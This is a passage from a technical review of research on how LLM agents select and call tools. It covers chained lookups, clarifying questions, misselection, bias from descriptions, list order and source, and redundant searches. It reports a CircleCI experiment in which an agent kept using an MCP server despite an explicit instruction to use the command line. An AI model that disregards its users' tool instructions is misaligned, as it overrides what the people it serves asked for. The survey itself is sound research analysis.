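Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, isolated the problem by using artificial functions that have meaningless names and return three-digit numbers. The agent must work out which function's output to pass to which other function. If it passes a wrong number, the function returns another wrong number without an error, much as a database would if queried about the wrong product. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% with 10 and 15.0% with 20. These rates are roughly what one would expect if each call were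 correct 91% to 94% of the time.

The models usually wrote valid calls but filled in wrong or outdated values. A simple change to the harness, restating the values returned by earlier calls at each step, raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The values were already in the context, so the model's difficulty was using the right one at the right time. In the kettle example, the harness would add a line such as "product: K40; supplier: Norvik; recall: 12 March" before each step. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may need this less.

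A search for a correct value can still fail if the next source records it differently. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies that were building data agents and found that this problem was common. They reproduced it in a benchmark of 104 questions. For example, a book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and the agent has to recognize that the two IDs refer to the same book. The kettle agent would have this problem if the contracts listed the K40 under Norvik's own part number, because a search for "K40" might miss the contract.

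In one dataset, the researchers had garbled the identifiers differently from row to row. When they stopped warning the agents about this, the agents didn't discover it and returned wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool calls fell from 49 to 23 per attempt.

### From the right sources to a finished workflow

Luo and colleagues followed four models from choosing databases to getting query results. The table shows one setting, in which Hermes chose the databases and there were no clarifying questions. The half tasks in the table come from ambiguous requests.

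| Model | Right databases | Right structure too | Every query right too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 482.5 | 282 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 489.5 | 269.5 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 455 | 253 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 421.5 | 235 | 87 |

Claude completed 94 of 815 tasks (11.5%). Each model ran in 12 settings, which varied how the agent chose databases and wrote queries. Median success rates across these settings ranged from 6.69% to 7.98%, depending on the model.

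One possible cause is that the model writing the SQL fails to identify which part of the request concerns its database. Luo and colleagues tested this by having the agent write a separate request for each database. For the contract store, the request might be "list Norvik's prices for the K40 before and after 12 March". The share of correct queries rose to 16–22%, from 8–12% when every database received the whole question. Full-workflow success rose only slightly, from 6.7–7.5% to 6.9–9.7%. Here too, the whole set of queries has to be right. If a task needs three queries and each is right 20% of the time, all three are right less than 1% of the time.

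Some of the failures probably come from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the user asks for the movie-list titles of user 32172230. The reference query also checks that the user is eligible for a trial, and another part of the task requires exactly five film titles. Neither condition is in the request, so even a perfect agent would have to guess them. Luo and colleagues disclose these mismatches but say they can't estimate how many tasks have them, so it's unknown how many of the failures are due to agents' errors. They also found stock phrases such as "registered data sources" in 242 of the 291 Exploratory requests, which could give away the task type.

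The difficulty of choosing sources also depends on how many are available. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, each question needs two to six databases, and the agent receives descriptions of them at the start. The best of three agents, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly, and a ReAct agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 52%. Only 11% of the wrong answers came from using the wrong data. Another 31% came from a plan that couldn't have worked, and 57% came from mistakes in carrying out a good plan, such as a text pattern for "male" that also matched "female".

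GPT-5 assigned those causes, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on 20 of 30 cases, so the shares are approximate. Both GPT-5 and the reviewer ranked wrong data well below the other two causes. An agent with three well-described sources is closer to this situation than to one where it must choose among 66 databases listed under code names.

### Asking the user

An agent can treat a clarifying question as one more action, alongside searching and answering. Luo and colleagues tested this on their 105 Interactive tasks. In one task, the user asks, "How many courses are offered by the department?" The answer is in one college's database if the user means Physics and in another's if the user means Computer Info. Systems. The agent could ask one question before choosing, and a simulated user answered it if it was about the right ambiguity.

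When the models could ask one clarifying question, the share of tasks in which they chose the right database rose from 18–20% to 58–61%. Without the question, the best possible score was 50%, because each request has two equally likely meanings and one choice can match only one of them. The models scored well below that, so ambiguity wasn't their only problem. After asking, they switched from a wrong database to the right one in 43–46% of cases and from the right one to a wrong one in about 2%.

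Full-workflow success on these tasks rose from zero to 36–38%. The zero is partly an artifact of the scoring, because an agent also had to label the task "interactive" to pass, and agents that couldn't ask questions almost never did. Over the whole benchmark, the median rose to between 11.44% and 13.25%, and the best single setting reached 16.99%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the ambiguous tasks, which make up 13% of the total.

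The conditions favored asking because each request had exactly two meanings, the simulated user knew which one applied, and the models asked a question 95% to 100% of the time. The comparison also covers only ambiguous requests, so it doesn't measure how often agents would ask needless questions.

Agents ask much less often when the ambiguity appears partway through a search. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 211 mostly Chinese questions with 463 ambiguous points, about 2.2 per question. For example, a description may fit several people, or a ranking may depend on an unstated criterion. Eleven models averaged only 0.07 to 0.84 clarifying questions per task. The questions they asked were mostly good, so their main weakness was in deciding to ask. Many models kept searching instead, which often gave worse results than guessing.

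Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and scored about the same.

For the kettle agent, a sensible rule is to ask the user when two sources would give different answers and nothing in the conversation favors one. If neither lookup takes much time or money, it can also report both prices and label them clearly.

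### Agents that browse manuals

Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, tested a ReAct agent on work that requires many linked lookups. The sources are all parts of reference manuals, but the agent reaches them through separate tools and has to carry results from one tool to the next. All the tests used GPT-5.

In each of the medical task's 1,000 cases, the agent reads a hospital discharge summary and has to list the correct diagnosis codes, about 13 per patient. It has eight tools for browsing an index of terms, a list of codes and a set of guidelines. The agent finds a possible code in the index, then checks the list to confirm it or find a more specific one that is required. The guidelines may then require another code. For example, if a patient has constipation caused by opioids, the agent also has to code the drug's adverse effect.

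In the legal task, the agent reads the facts of a US federal criminal case and calculates the offense level, a number that helps determine the sentence. The task has 200 cases and seven tools. The agent has to find the statute, use an appendix to find the right guideline for it, and apply the guideline's adjustments. If there are several charges, it may have to do this for each and combine the results. In one case, two groups of charges at levels 30 and 29 combine to 32, and a reduction for accepting responsibility brings the total to 29.

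Soni and colleagues compared four methods. The first retrieves passages once and then answers, while the second can retrieve repeatedly. The third is the ReAct agent with its browsing tools. The fourth gives the same tools to a series of specialized workers that each handle one stage and pass on a short report. Recall is the share of the correct codes that a method found.

| Method | Medical: all codes right (%) | Medical: recall (%) | Medical: main diagnosis right (%) | Legal: level right (%) | Legal: average error (levels) |
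|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 1 | 33 | 42.7 | 7.5 | 2.87 |
| Repeated retrieval | 1 | 37 | 45.7 | 11 | 2.80 |
| ReAct with browsing tools | 1 | 26.8 | 20 | 15.5 | 3.04 |
| Staged workers | 0.7 | 27.4 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 2.34 |

On the legal task, the ReAct loop gave 31 exact answers out of 200, while single retrieval gave 15. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loop's lead of nine exact answers over repeated retrieval could be. When the loop was wrong, it tended to be further off than the other methods, so its average error was the largest. The staged workers had the smallest average error, but 35 of their 200 cases ended without an answer because a content filter blocked the statutes they had retrieved.

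On the medical task, the ReAct loop did worse than single retrieval. It found fewer of the codes and named the main diagnosis correctly less than half as often. The score for getting all codes right doesn't reflect this difference because it is near zero for every method. With 13 codes per patient, even a method that found each code 95% of the time would find them all for only about half of the patients.

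The staged workers had the same tools as ReAct and almost the same recall, while both methods that searched the manuals' text found more codes. This suggests that the narrow tools, which open one heading or code at a time, made it harder to find all the codes. The tools can't explain ReAct's poor results on the main diagnosis, since the staged workers scored best on it.

Soni and colleagues also read 50 of the ReAct agent's failed attempts, 25 from each task. In 22 of the 25 medical attempts, the first visible error was an inconsistency that usually began with a wrong index term or code family. The agent then followed the manual correctly from the wrong starting point, so each later lookup seemed to fit the one before it.

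## Tool misselection

Tool misselection means calling a tool that serves the current need worse than another available tool would, judged by what the agent knew at that step. It doesn't include looking up the wrong term in the right index, which is a mistake in the call's arguments.

In symbols, let *V*(*a* | *c*ₜ) be the expected value of calling tool *a* with sensible arguments, minus the cost of the call, given the context *c*ₜ. Calling *a* is misselection if some other available tool *b* has

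*V*(*b* | *c*ₜ) > *V*(*a* | *c*ₜ)

Suppose the kettle agent knows that Norvik supplies the K40 and now needs Norvik's prices before and after the recall. It could go wrong in four ways.

| What the agent does | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Queries the sales database, although its description rules out purchase prices | Misselection |
| Searches the contract store for "Norvik delivery times" | Right tool, wrong argument |
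| Calls `search_prices`, which doesn't exist | Nonexistent tool |
| Searches the contract store for Norvik's prices, but nobody has filed the June amendment | Reasonable choice that turned out badly |

The harness can catch some of these failures by checking each call against the list of tools. Such a check detects invented tool names, missing or undeclared arguments, and values of the wrong type (*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, 2026). The check can't detect misselection, because a query to the sales database is a valid call even when the question calls for a different source.

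Whether a call is misselection also depends on the tool descriptions. If the sales database is described only as "Queries company data", choosing it isn't misselection, because the fault is in the description, which the developer has to fix.

Published error rates are based on different definitions of a selection error. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) counts leaving out a required tool as a selection error, and reports it as the most frequent kind, although an agent can leave out one source and choose all the others well. The rates also depend on how many tasks a model attempts. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) gives a wrong-tool rate of 24% for Grok-4 and 8% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, but Gemini refused 25% of tasks and Grok-4 only 4%, so Gemini had fewer chances to choose the wrong tool.

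### When two tools would both serve

The definition is harder to apply when two tools can answer the same question. Suppose the company keeps a copy of its sales database that updates every night. Querying the copy is free, but querying the live database costs €0.20.

For last year's K40 sales, both give the same number, so calling the live database is misselection, but it wastes only 20 cents. For today's sales, the copy is useless. For this month's sales, the copy is missing at most one day. Let *s* be the probability that the missing day makes the answer wrong enough to matter, and *L* the cost of such an error. The live database is the better choice if

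*s* · *L* > €0.20

With *s* = 1% and *L* = €50, the expected loss from using the copy is €0.50, so the agent should pay for the live query. With *L* = €10, the expected loss is €0.10, and the copy is better. The definition covers every case, but the agent can apply it only if the descriptions show how old the copy is and what each query costs. A simple count of misselections would also give the wasted 20 cents the same weight as the useless answer about today's sales.

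### How often models choose a worse tool

Measuring misselection requires tools that are known to be worse, so in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) added variants of real tools with six kinds of flaw to an agent's list. Eight models worked through 120 tasks three times, with the tools in a different order each time. For each kind of flaw, the table gives the share of tasks on which a model called a tool with that flaw at least once, counting only tasks where one was present.

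| Planted tool | Six hosted models, average (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises powers the task doesn't need | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Needs a login that its description omits | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Covers only one special case | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Returns cached data | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Has an outdated date or version | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Requires an argument the agent can't supply | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

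The hosted models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, rarely chose an outdated tool when the description indicated its age. Llama 3.1 8B made this mistake much more often. For example, it called `news_search_2023` when asked for the latest news on a climate summit.

Most of the hosted models' errors are in the first two rows, and it is doubtful that these count as misselection. GPT-4.1 converted five miles to kilometers with `advanced_convert_units`, which advertised "research-grade" accuracy. The task didn't need such accuracy, but nothing in the description suggested that the tool would do worse than the plain one. A model also couldn't have known about a login requirement that the description left out. On the other four rows, where the flaw was visible, the hosted models averaged under 3%.

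Models still differed widely in how often they called planted tools. Averaged over tasks, these tools received 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls, 18% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of GPT-4.1's. When an agent called a planted tool, it succeeded in 52% of runs if it later switched to a correct tool and in 16% if it didn't. Stronger models switch more often and also do better in general, so switching explains only part of that gap.

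*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined real failures on a standard set of tool-calling tests by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its context. The correct tool's description got the most attention in 80% of the failures, against 21% expected by chance. Moving or repeating that description in the prompt repaired at most 23% of the failures, while interventions inside the model, at the point of decision, repaired 59% to 91%. At least for models of the size tested, 3 to 32 billion parameters, making the right tool more prominent won't prevent most misselection.

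### Bias among interchangeable tools

A model can also favor one tool for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 10 clusters of tools, each for a task such as weather forecasting or translation. Each cluster contained five APIs (online services that a program can call) from the marketplace RapidAPI. The researchers used embeddings to find similar APIs, had GPT-4 remove any that couldn't do the same job, and checked the clusters by hand. They then prepared 100 questions per cluster that all five APIs could answer.

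Each model answered every question five times. The list of APIs rotated by one place each time, so each API was in each position once. If *P*ᵢ is the share of calls that went to API *i*, and *K* is the number of APIs, the bias toward particular APIs is

δ(API) = ½ · Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

The bias is the share of calls that would have to go to different APIs to make all the shares equal. For example, if five APIs get 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the calls, the bias is ½ · (0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.4. The maximum with five APIs is 0.8, when one gets every call. The same formula applied to list positions gives δ(position), and the overall score is the average of the two.

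| Model | API bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Six of the seven models had average scores between 0.33 and 0.38, which is close to extreme bias. A model that always called the first API on the list would score 0.8 for position bias and, because of the rotation, 0 for API bias, which averages 0.4. A model that always called the same API would also average 0.4. In most clusters one kind of bias was high and the other low, so the models seem to have relied on position when no API stood out.

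All five APIs can do the job, so the unequal shares reflect bias rather than differences in usefulness. The benchmark can't measure error, because no choice in it is wrong. An agent that always used one good weather service would have the maximum API bias without ever giving a user a worse forecast. The unequal shares matter to competing providers, but they harm users only if the favored service is slower, more expensive or less accurate.

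### What drives the bias

Blankenstein and colleagues say that the similarity between the question and an API's description has the strongest influence on which API a model chooses. Their correlations support this only weakly. This similarity correlated with an API's share of calls at 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but at 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance. A regression on seven features, including similarity, length and promotional words, explained 14% to 39% of the variation in that share, depending on the model. With only 50 APIs, seven irrelevant features would explain about 14% by chance.

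Their experiments are better evidence that descriptions matter. When they replaced the descriptions of tools and arguments with random text, 45% of Gemini's calls, on average, moved to a different API in the cluster. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less regular effect. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs reversed their shares in one cluster and changed little in another. Scrambling the descriptions made the models more biased overall, so descriptions can't be the only cause.

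Prior exposure to a tool also affects how often a model selects it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection API, that API's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an equal split would give it. Almost all of the increase came in the first third of the training. *AgentProv* (2026) attributes such preferences to a model's original training data and later training in tool use, and uses them to audit model providers.

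In the proposed remedy, a small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can answer the question, and ordinary code picks one of them at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's average bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a test with eight candidates per question, 99.6% of the tools the small model listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable tools.

A random pick makes sense only if the remaining tools are equally good. If the small model rated both the database and last night's copy of it as suitable, a random pick would send half the questions about today's sales to the copy. A developer with a few data sources of their own gains more from making the differences between them clear.

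### How wording changes the choice

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and edited the description of one. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool over ten times as much as the unedited one. The paper's first version, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, reported that adding a single assertive sentence to a tool's description increased its use more than sevenfold.

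The tools worked identically, so the text alone changed the choice, and the usual tool-calling protocols don't check a description against what the tool does. Developers should write all tool descriptions in the same plain style. If the vendor's text for the kettle agent's web search describes it as the best tool for any question, and the contract store has one dry sentence, the agent may look for Norvik's prices on the web, so the developer should rewrite the vendor's text.

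Wang (2026) found in *Advertising to Agents* that praising a tool can also lead agents to choose it when it can't do the job. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file, and the praised tool accepted at most 5 MB. Across four tasks with numeric limits like this one, praise increased how often GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate rose from 0% to 21% on the two tasks it was given. When the limit was a region or a language, neither model chose the inadequate tool.

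Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time with plain prose without the praise. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and both models are small.

Argument names also affect which tool a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, tools that differed in one detail. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When that field was called `receiver` instead, they chose the tool 35% to 51% of the time. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an ID number,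 and the users had supplied email addresses. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the effect.

Li and colleagues changed the argument names, which Blankenstein and colleagues left intact in *BiasBusters*. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict, since scrambling the argument descriptions had the least effect of all the changes in *BiasBusters*.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a real difference between tools overrides these habits. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was second on the list. When that tool also had a field named `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time, so an awkward name sometimes led them to pick a tool that couldn't do what the user had asked.

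List order matters most when the descriptions give the model little basis for choosing. For two ordering tools that differed only in name, all five models chose the first one 92% to 100% of the time. The bias doesn't always favor the first tool, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first tool in that test, but in one of Wang's tests with two neutral descriptions it chose the first only 21% of the time. To find out whether an agent prefers a tool regardless of its position, a developer has to test the agent with the tools in several orders.

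### Bias among results

An agent that has called the right tool can still favor some results because of their source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 12 models running a ReAct loop with web search. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, and saw up to ten results per search. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from.

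The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each website, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. They converted each rating into a preference score:

τ = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1 + ν*e*^(β/2))

An average website has β = 0, and ν accounts for cases where the agent selected both results or neither. A score of τ = 0.10 means the agent selects a website's results 10 percentage points more often than an average website's.

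All 12 models favored some websites and avoided others. For the four most common websites in each of the three areas, 110 of the 144 scores differed reliably from zero. The median score was +15 points for favored websites and −18 for avoided ones. Ten models favored Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues paired results so that one met a requirement the other didn't. When the agent selected only one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favored website and the better one came from an avoided website. It chose the worse result 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

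The 68% may partly reflect real quality. The judge saw only titles and short extracts, so a website could have become a favorite through clearer listings or other merits that the judge didn't score. Two further experiments changed only the source information:

- Revealing web addresses and source names raised the scores of favored websites by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided ones by 5.9. These shifts are well below the typical scores of 15 and 18 points, so other differences between the results probably account for much of the preference.
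- Swapping the labels on pairs of results made the same text more popular under a favored website's name for every model and in every area. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 points and was largest for shopping.

Missing information makes the preference stronger. When a user set a price limit and a listing had no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favored store usually has low prices. An agent should check the price if it can, even though that guess may be sensible. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced selections of the favored store's product by 3 to 28 points across the five models tested, but all five still chose it at least 59% of the time.

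Telling the model that the web address has nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling it that the other store is usually cheap cut the favored store's share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, and the developer has to know which store the model avoids. Retraining worked better in three small models. Training them on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced how often they chose Amazon's product over equally suitable ones from other stores, from 54%–63% of the time to 50%–52%.

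Better tool descriptions wouldn't remove this bias, because it acts after the agent has chosen its tool. When a search result leaves out the recall date, the kettle agent should fetch the regulator's notice rather than infer the date from whichever website looks most trustworthy.

### A case from CircleCI

CircleCI, a company whose software automatically builds and tests code, found that agents were ignoring its instructions about which tool to use. It had given customers a prompt that told an agent to investigate failures with the company's command-line tool, but fewer people ran the command than copied the prompt. *When MCP is present, it always wins* (Sandoval, 2026) describes the experiment that followed. Claude Sonnet 5 had to diagnose a failed run using the command-line tool, an MCP server, a web API or some combination of them. The experiment had ten conditions, with 27 samples in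 each.

When the MCP server was available, the agent almost always used it, even when told to use the command line. Without the server, it preferred the web API. When asked to justify its choices, it wrote that the API gave structured output and needed no interactive login. Both were also true of the command-line tool, but the prompt hadn't mentioned either. After Sandoval added these facts and some example commands, the share of sessions using the command line rose from 0% to 100%, but the agent still preferred the MCP server when it was available.

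Under the definition, choosing the API over the command line was reasonable when the agent was free to choose, because the missing facts weren't in its context. Using the MCP server against an explicit instruction is harder to excuse, because the instruction was in the context and was part of what the user needed.

This is one company's report on one model, one task and its own products. Sandoval gives no figures on diagnosis quality, so it is unknown whether the agent's choice made the diagnoses worse. The agent's stated reasons may not have caused its choices, although its behavior changed when the prompt corrected those reasons. Sandoval attributes the server's advantage to its tool definitions, which are already in the context in structured form, while the command-line tool has only a prose description. The experiment didn't give both tools the same kind of description, which would have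 tested this explanation.

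## Redundant calls

An agent can pick the right tool and still call it more often than it needs to. A redundant call is one that could not be expected to add information to what the trajectory already holds. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *H*ₜ the trajectory up to step *t*, and *O* the result that a call would return. The call is redundant if

I(*Y*; *O* | *H*ₜ) ≈ 0

Here I is again mutual information, and the bar means "given". The new result would reveal nothing more about the answer to someone who knows everything in the trajectory. As with misselection, we judge redundancy by what the agent could expect before the call, so a search that had a fair chance of finding the recall notice isn't redundant just because it failed. Redundancy depends on what earlier calls returned, which distinguishes it from calling a tool on a question that needs none.

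### Wasteful repeats and useful ones

The kettle agent could repeat itself in several ways, and only some of them waste a call.

| What the agent does | Could it add information? |
|---|---|
| Searches the contract store for "Norvik price list" twice in a row | No, the store hasn't changed |
| Searches for "Norvik price list", then "price list Norvik" | Hardly ever |
| Searches for "Norvik amendment" and gets only the January price list again | Yes, although it didn't |
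| Repeats a web search that timed out | Yes, the first call returned nothing |
| Queries today's sales again an hour later | Yes, the data has changed |
| Reopens the January price list to check whether it has a clause on price increases | Yes, if the agent saw only an extract before |

Rereading is the hardest case to classify as redundant or useful. If an agent rereads a price list that is still in its context, the second copy adds no new information, but it may help a model that overlooked a clause the first time. If the harness has replaced the list with a summary, the full text is still in the record but the model can't see it. In an example from *MEMTRACK* (2025), a test of agents working across chat messages, tickets and files, a GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls.

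An exact repeat of a call can return something new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call that gets the same result. It tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls. When the agent had the full history in its context, 6.6% of its actions were loops and another 8.9% were repeated calls that got a different result. CodeGym's tools change the state of the task, so useful repeats are probably rarer in a fixed document store.

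Live sources are less stable. *TwinHash* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stored result could replace a repeated call. For database lookups, the stored result could replace 87.9% of repeats and was never wrong. For web searches, retrieval-augmented queries and calls to other language models, the new output differed from the stored one in 18% to 100% of repeats, depending on the tool. A different output may still contain nothing useful.

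Paraphrased queries are harder to count. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues had four models look up facts such as publication years and growth rates. In 9% of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries, the second was the same search with different word order, formatting or synonyms. For example, one agent followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million real search requests, reports that about a third of the agents' moves in fact-seeking sessions were repetitions. The two papers define repetition differently, so the difference between their figures is weak evidence about which agents make more redundant calls.

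### What a call count hides

The number of calls an agent makes doesn't show how many were necessary. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 trajectories from two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools. A judge model marked each call that the agent could have dropped or merged with an adjacent call. At least one such call appeared in 183 trajectories, and 68% of all calls were removable. The table covers those 183 trajectories, and a trajectory can appear in more than one row.

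| Kind of waste | Share of trajectories (%) | Wrong answers among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new and relevant | 90.7 | 42.2 |
| Near-identical repeats | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| Side searches while a useful clue went unused | 41.5 | 73.7 |

The most common kind of waste had the weakest link to wrong answers, so an agent's call count is a poor guide to how likely it is to answer wrongly. The error rates don't establish that repeating a call causes errors, since a long, failing search has more chances to contain every kind of waste. The 68% figure also overstates redundancy as defined here, because the judge knew how each task ended and could count a sensible search that found nothing as removable.

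### Six agents with the same search tool

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the comparison that linked parallel queries to accuracy, has the most detailed measurements of wasted searching. It ran six open-weight models in one ReAct harness on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Each search returned five results from the same index, and a second tool opened a full document. A run ended after 128 turns or 150 minutes if the agent hadn't answered.

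Human annotators marked about six evidence documents for each question. An average of 2.9 of these were key documents, whose content is enough to work out the answer. The table gives the medians per question for searches and context.

| Agent | Correct (%) | Key documents found (%) | Searches | Context (thousand tokens) | Repeated queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52 | 0.0 |
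| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66 | 0.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86 | 5.0 |

Of the six agents, the most accurate made the fewest searches and the least accurate made the most. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with evidence recall after 25 searches (r = 0.99) but only weakly with average context size (r = 0.16).

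Six points can support the first of these correlations but not the second. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.99 from six points is compatible with true values from about 0.91 to nearly 1, while one of 0.16 is compatible with values from −0.75 to 0.86. The second correlation was also calculated from mean context sizes, and using the medians in the table changes it to −0.81. The researchers give much narrower ranges, but they got them by resampling the questions, which doesn't show how the correlations would change with six other agents.

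Comparing agents on the same question gives better evidence because it holds difficulty constant. On 366 questions, some agents found a key document and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%, so the agents could rarely answer from memory. On questions where some agents were right and others wrong, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average. Searching less might not have helped the others, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep going.

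### Measuring repeated queries

The last column of the table comes from a simple comparison of each query with the one before it. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two queries, their overlap is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The second query counts as a repeat if J is at least 0.85 and as a new angle if J is below 0.25. "Norvik price list" and "price list Norvik" score 1, a repeat. But "Norvik price increase" and "Norvik raised prices" share only one of five distinct words and score 0.2, so the second counts as a new angle even though both are searches for the same information. The measure also misses a query repeated ten steps later. It therefore undercounts redundancy, probably by a lot.

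Agents that repeated calls more often tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.83), though with six agents a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Most of the pattern comes from gpt-oss-120b, and the link between repetition and failing to find a key document was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between agents. Repeated calls don't explain gpt-oss-120b's long searches. They make up 5% of its moves, or one or two per question, and without them it would still search about twice as often as GLM 5.1.

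Kimi K2.6 changed direction on 70% of its moves, more than any other agent, and had the second-highest accuracy, so changing direction often wasn't a sign of a weak agent.

### The long unproductive tail

Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches returned no new evidence document. Some of these returned evidence the agent already had (20% to 29% of all searches), and the rest returned no evidence.

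These figures overstate the redundancy. With only about six evidence documents to find, an agent that searches 32 times can find something new in at most 19% of its searches, even if it finds them all. A search that rules out a wrong candidate also gets no credit under the labels. One question described a US state through clues about its capital, its population growth and a governor's marriage, and asked for the state bird. Kimi K2.6 worked through Texas, Washington, California and Arizona before it reached Idaho and answered correctly after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 settled early on a region of India, made the other clues fit, and incorrectly named a Himalayan bird after 38 searches.

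Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but they found their last new evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later. Most of the extra length was a tail of searches that found nothing new. The median tail was one search for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b.

The tail of calls also fills the context. Search results made up 66% to 85% of it, far more than the documents the agents opened. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38% of the questions, nearly always because its context overflowed.

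A limit on searches would shorten the longest runs. The researchers estimate that stopping at 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and stopping at 40 would keep 97% to nearly 100%. They didn't run the agents with these limits. They counted a correct answer as kept if the agent had found its first key document by the limit, or had never found one, assuming it would have given the same answer if stopped. An agent may need more than one key document to answer correctly, so the real loss could be larger.

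### Evidence never found and evidence misused

A failed run has a retrieval gap if the agent found no key document and a utilization gap if it found at least one. Failed runs include those that gave a wrong answer and those that ended without one.

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In 55% to 67% of these gaps, the agent hadn't found any evidence documents, so it was searching in the wrong area. All six agents used the same index, so the differences in what they found must come from their queries. When an agent has found no evidence, rewording the same query probably won't help, but a search based on a different reading of the question could still succeed.

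The utilization gap covers more than one problem. In 43% of the gpt-oss-120b cases in this gap, the agent had found only some of the key documents, so part of the fault still lay in the search. In 71% of the Kimi K2.6 cases, the agent had found all of them, so more searching could not have helped.

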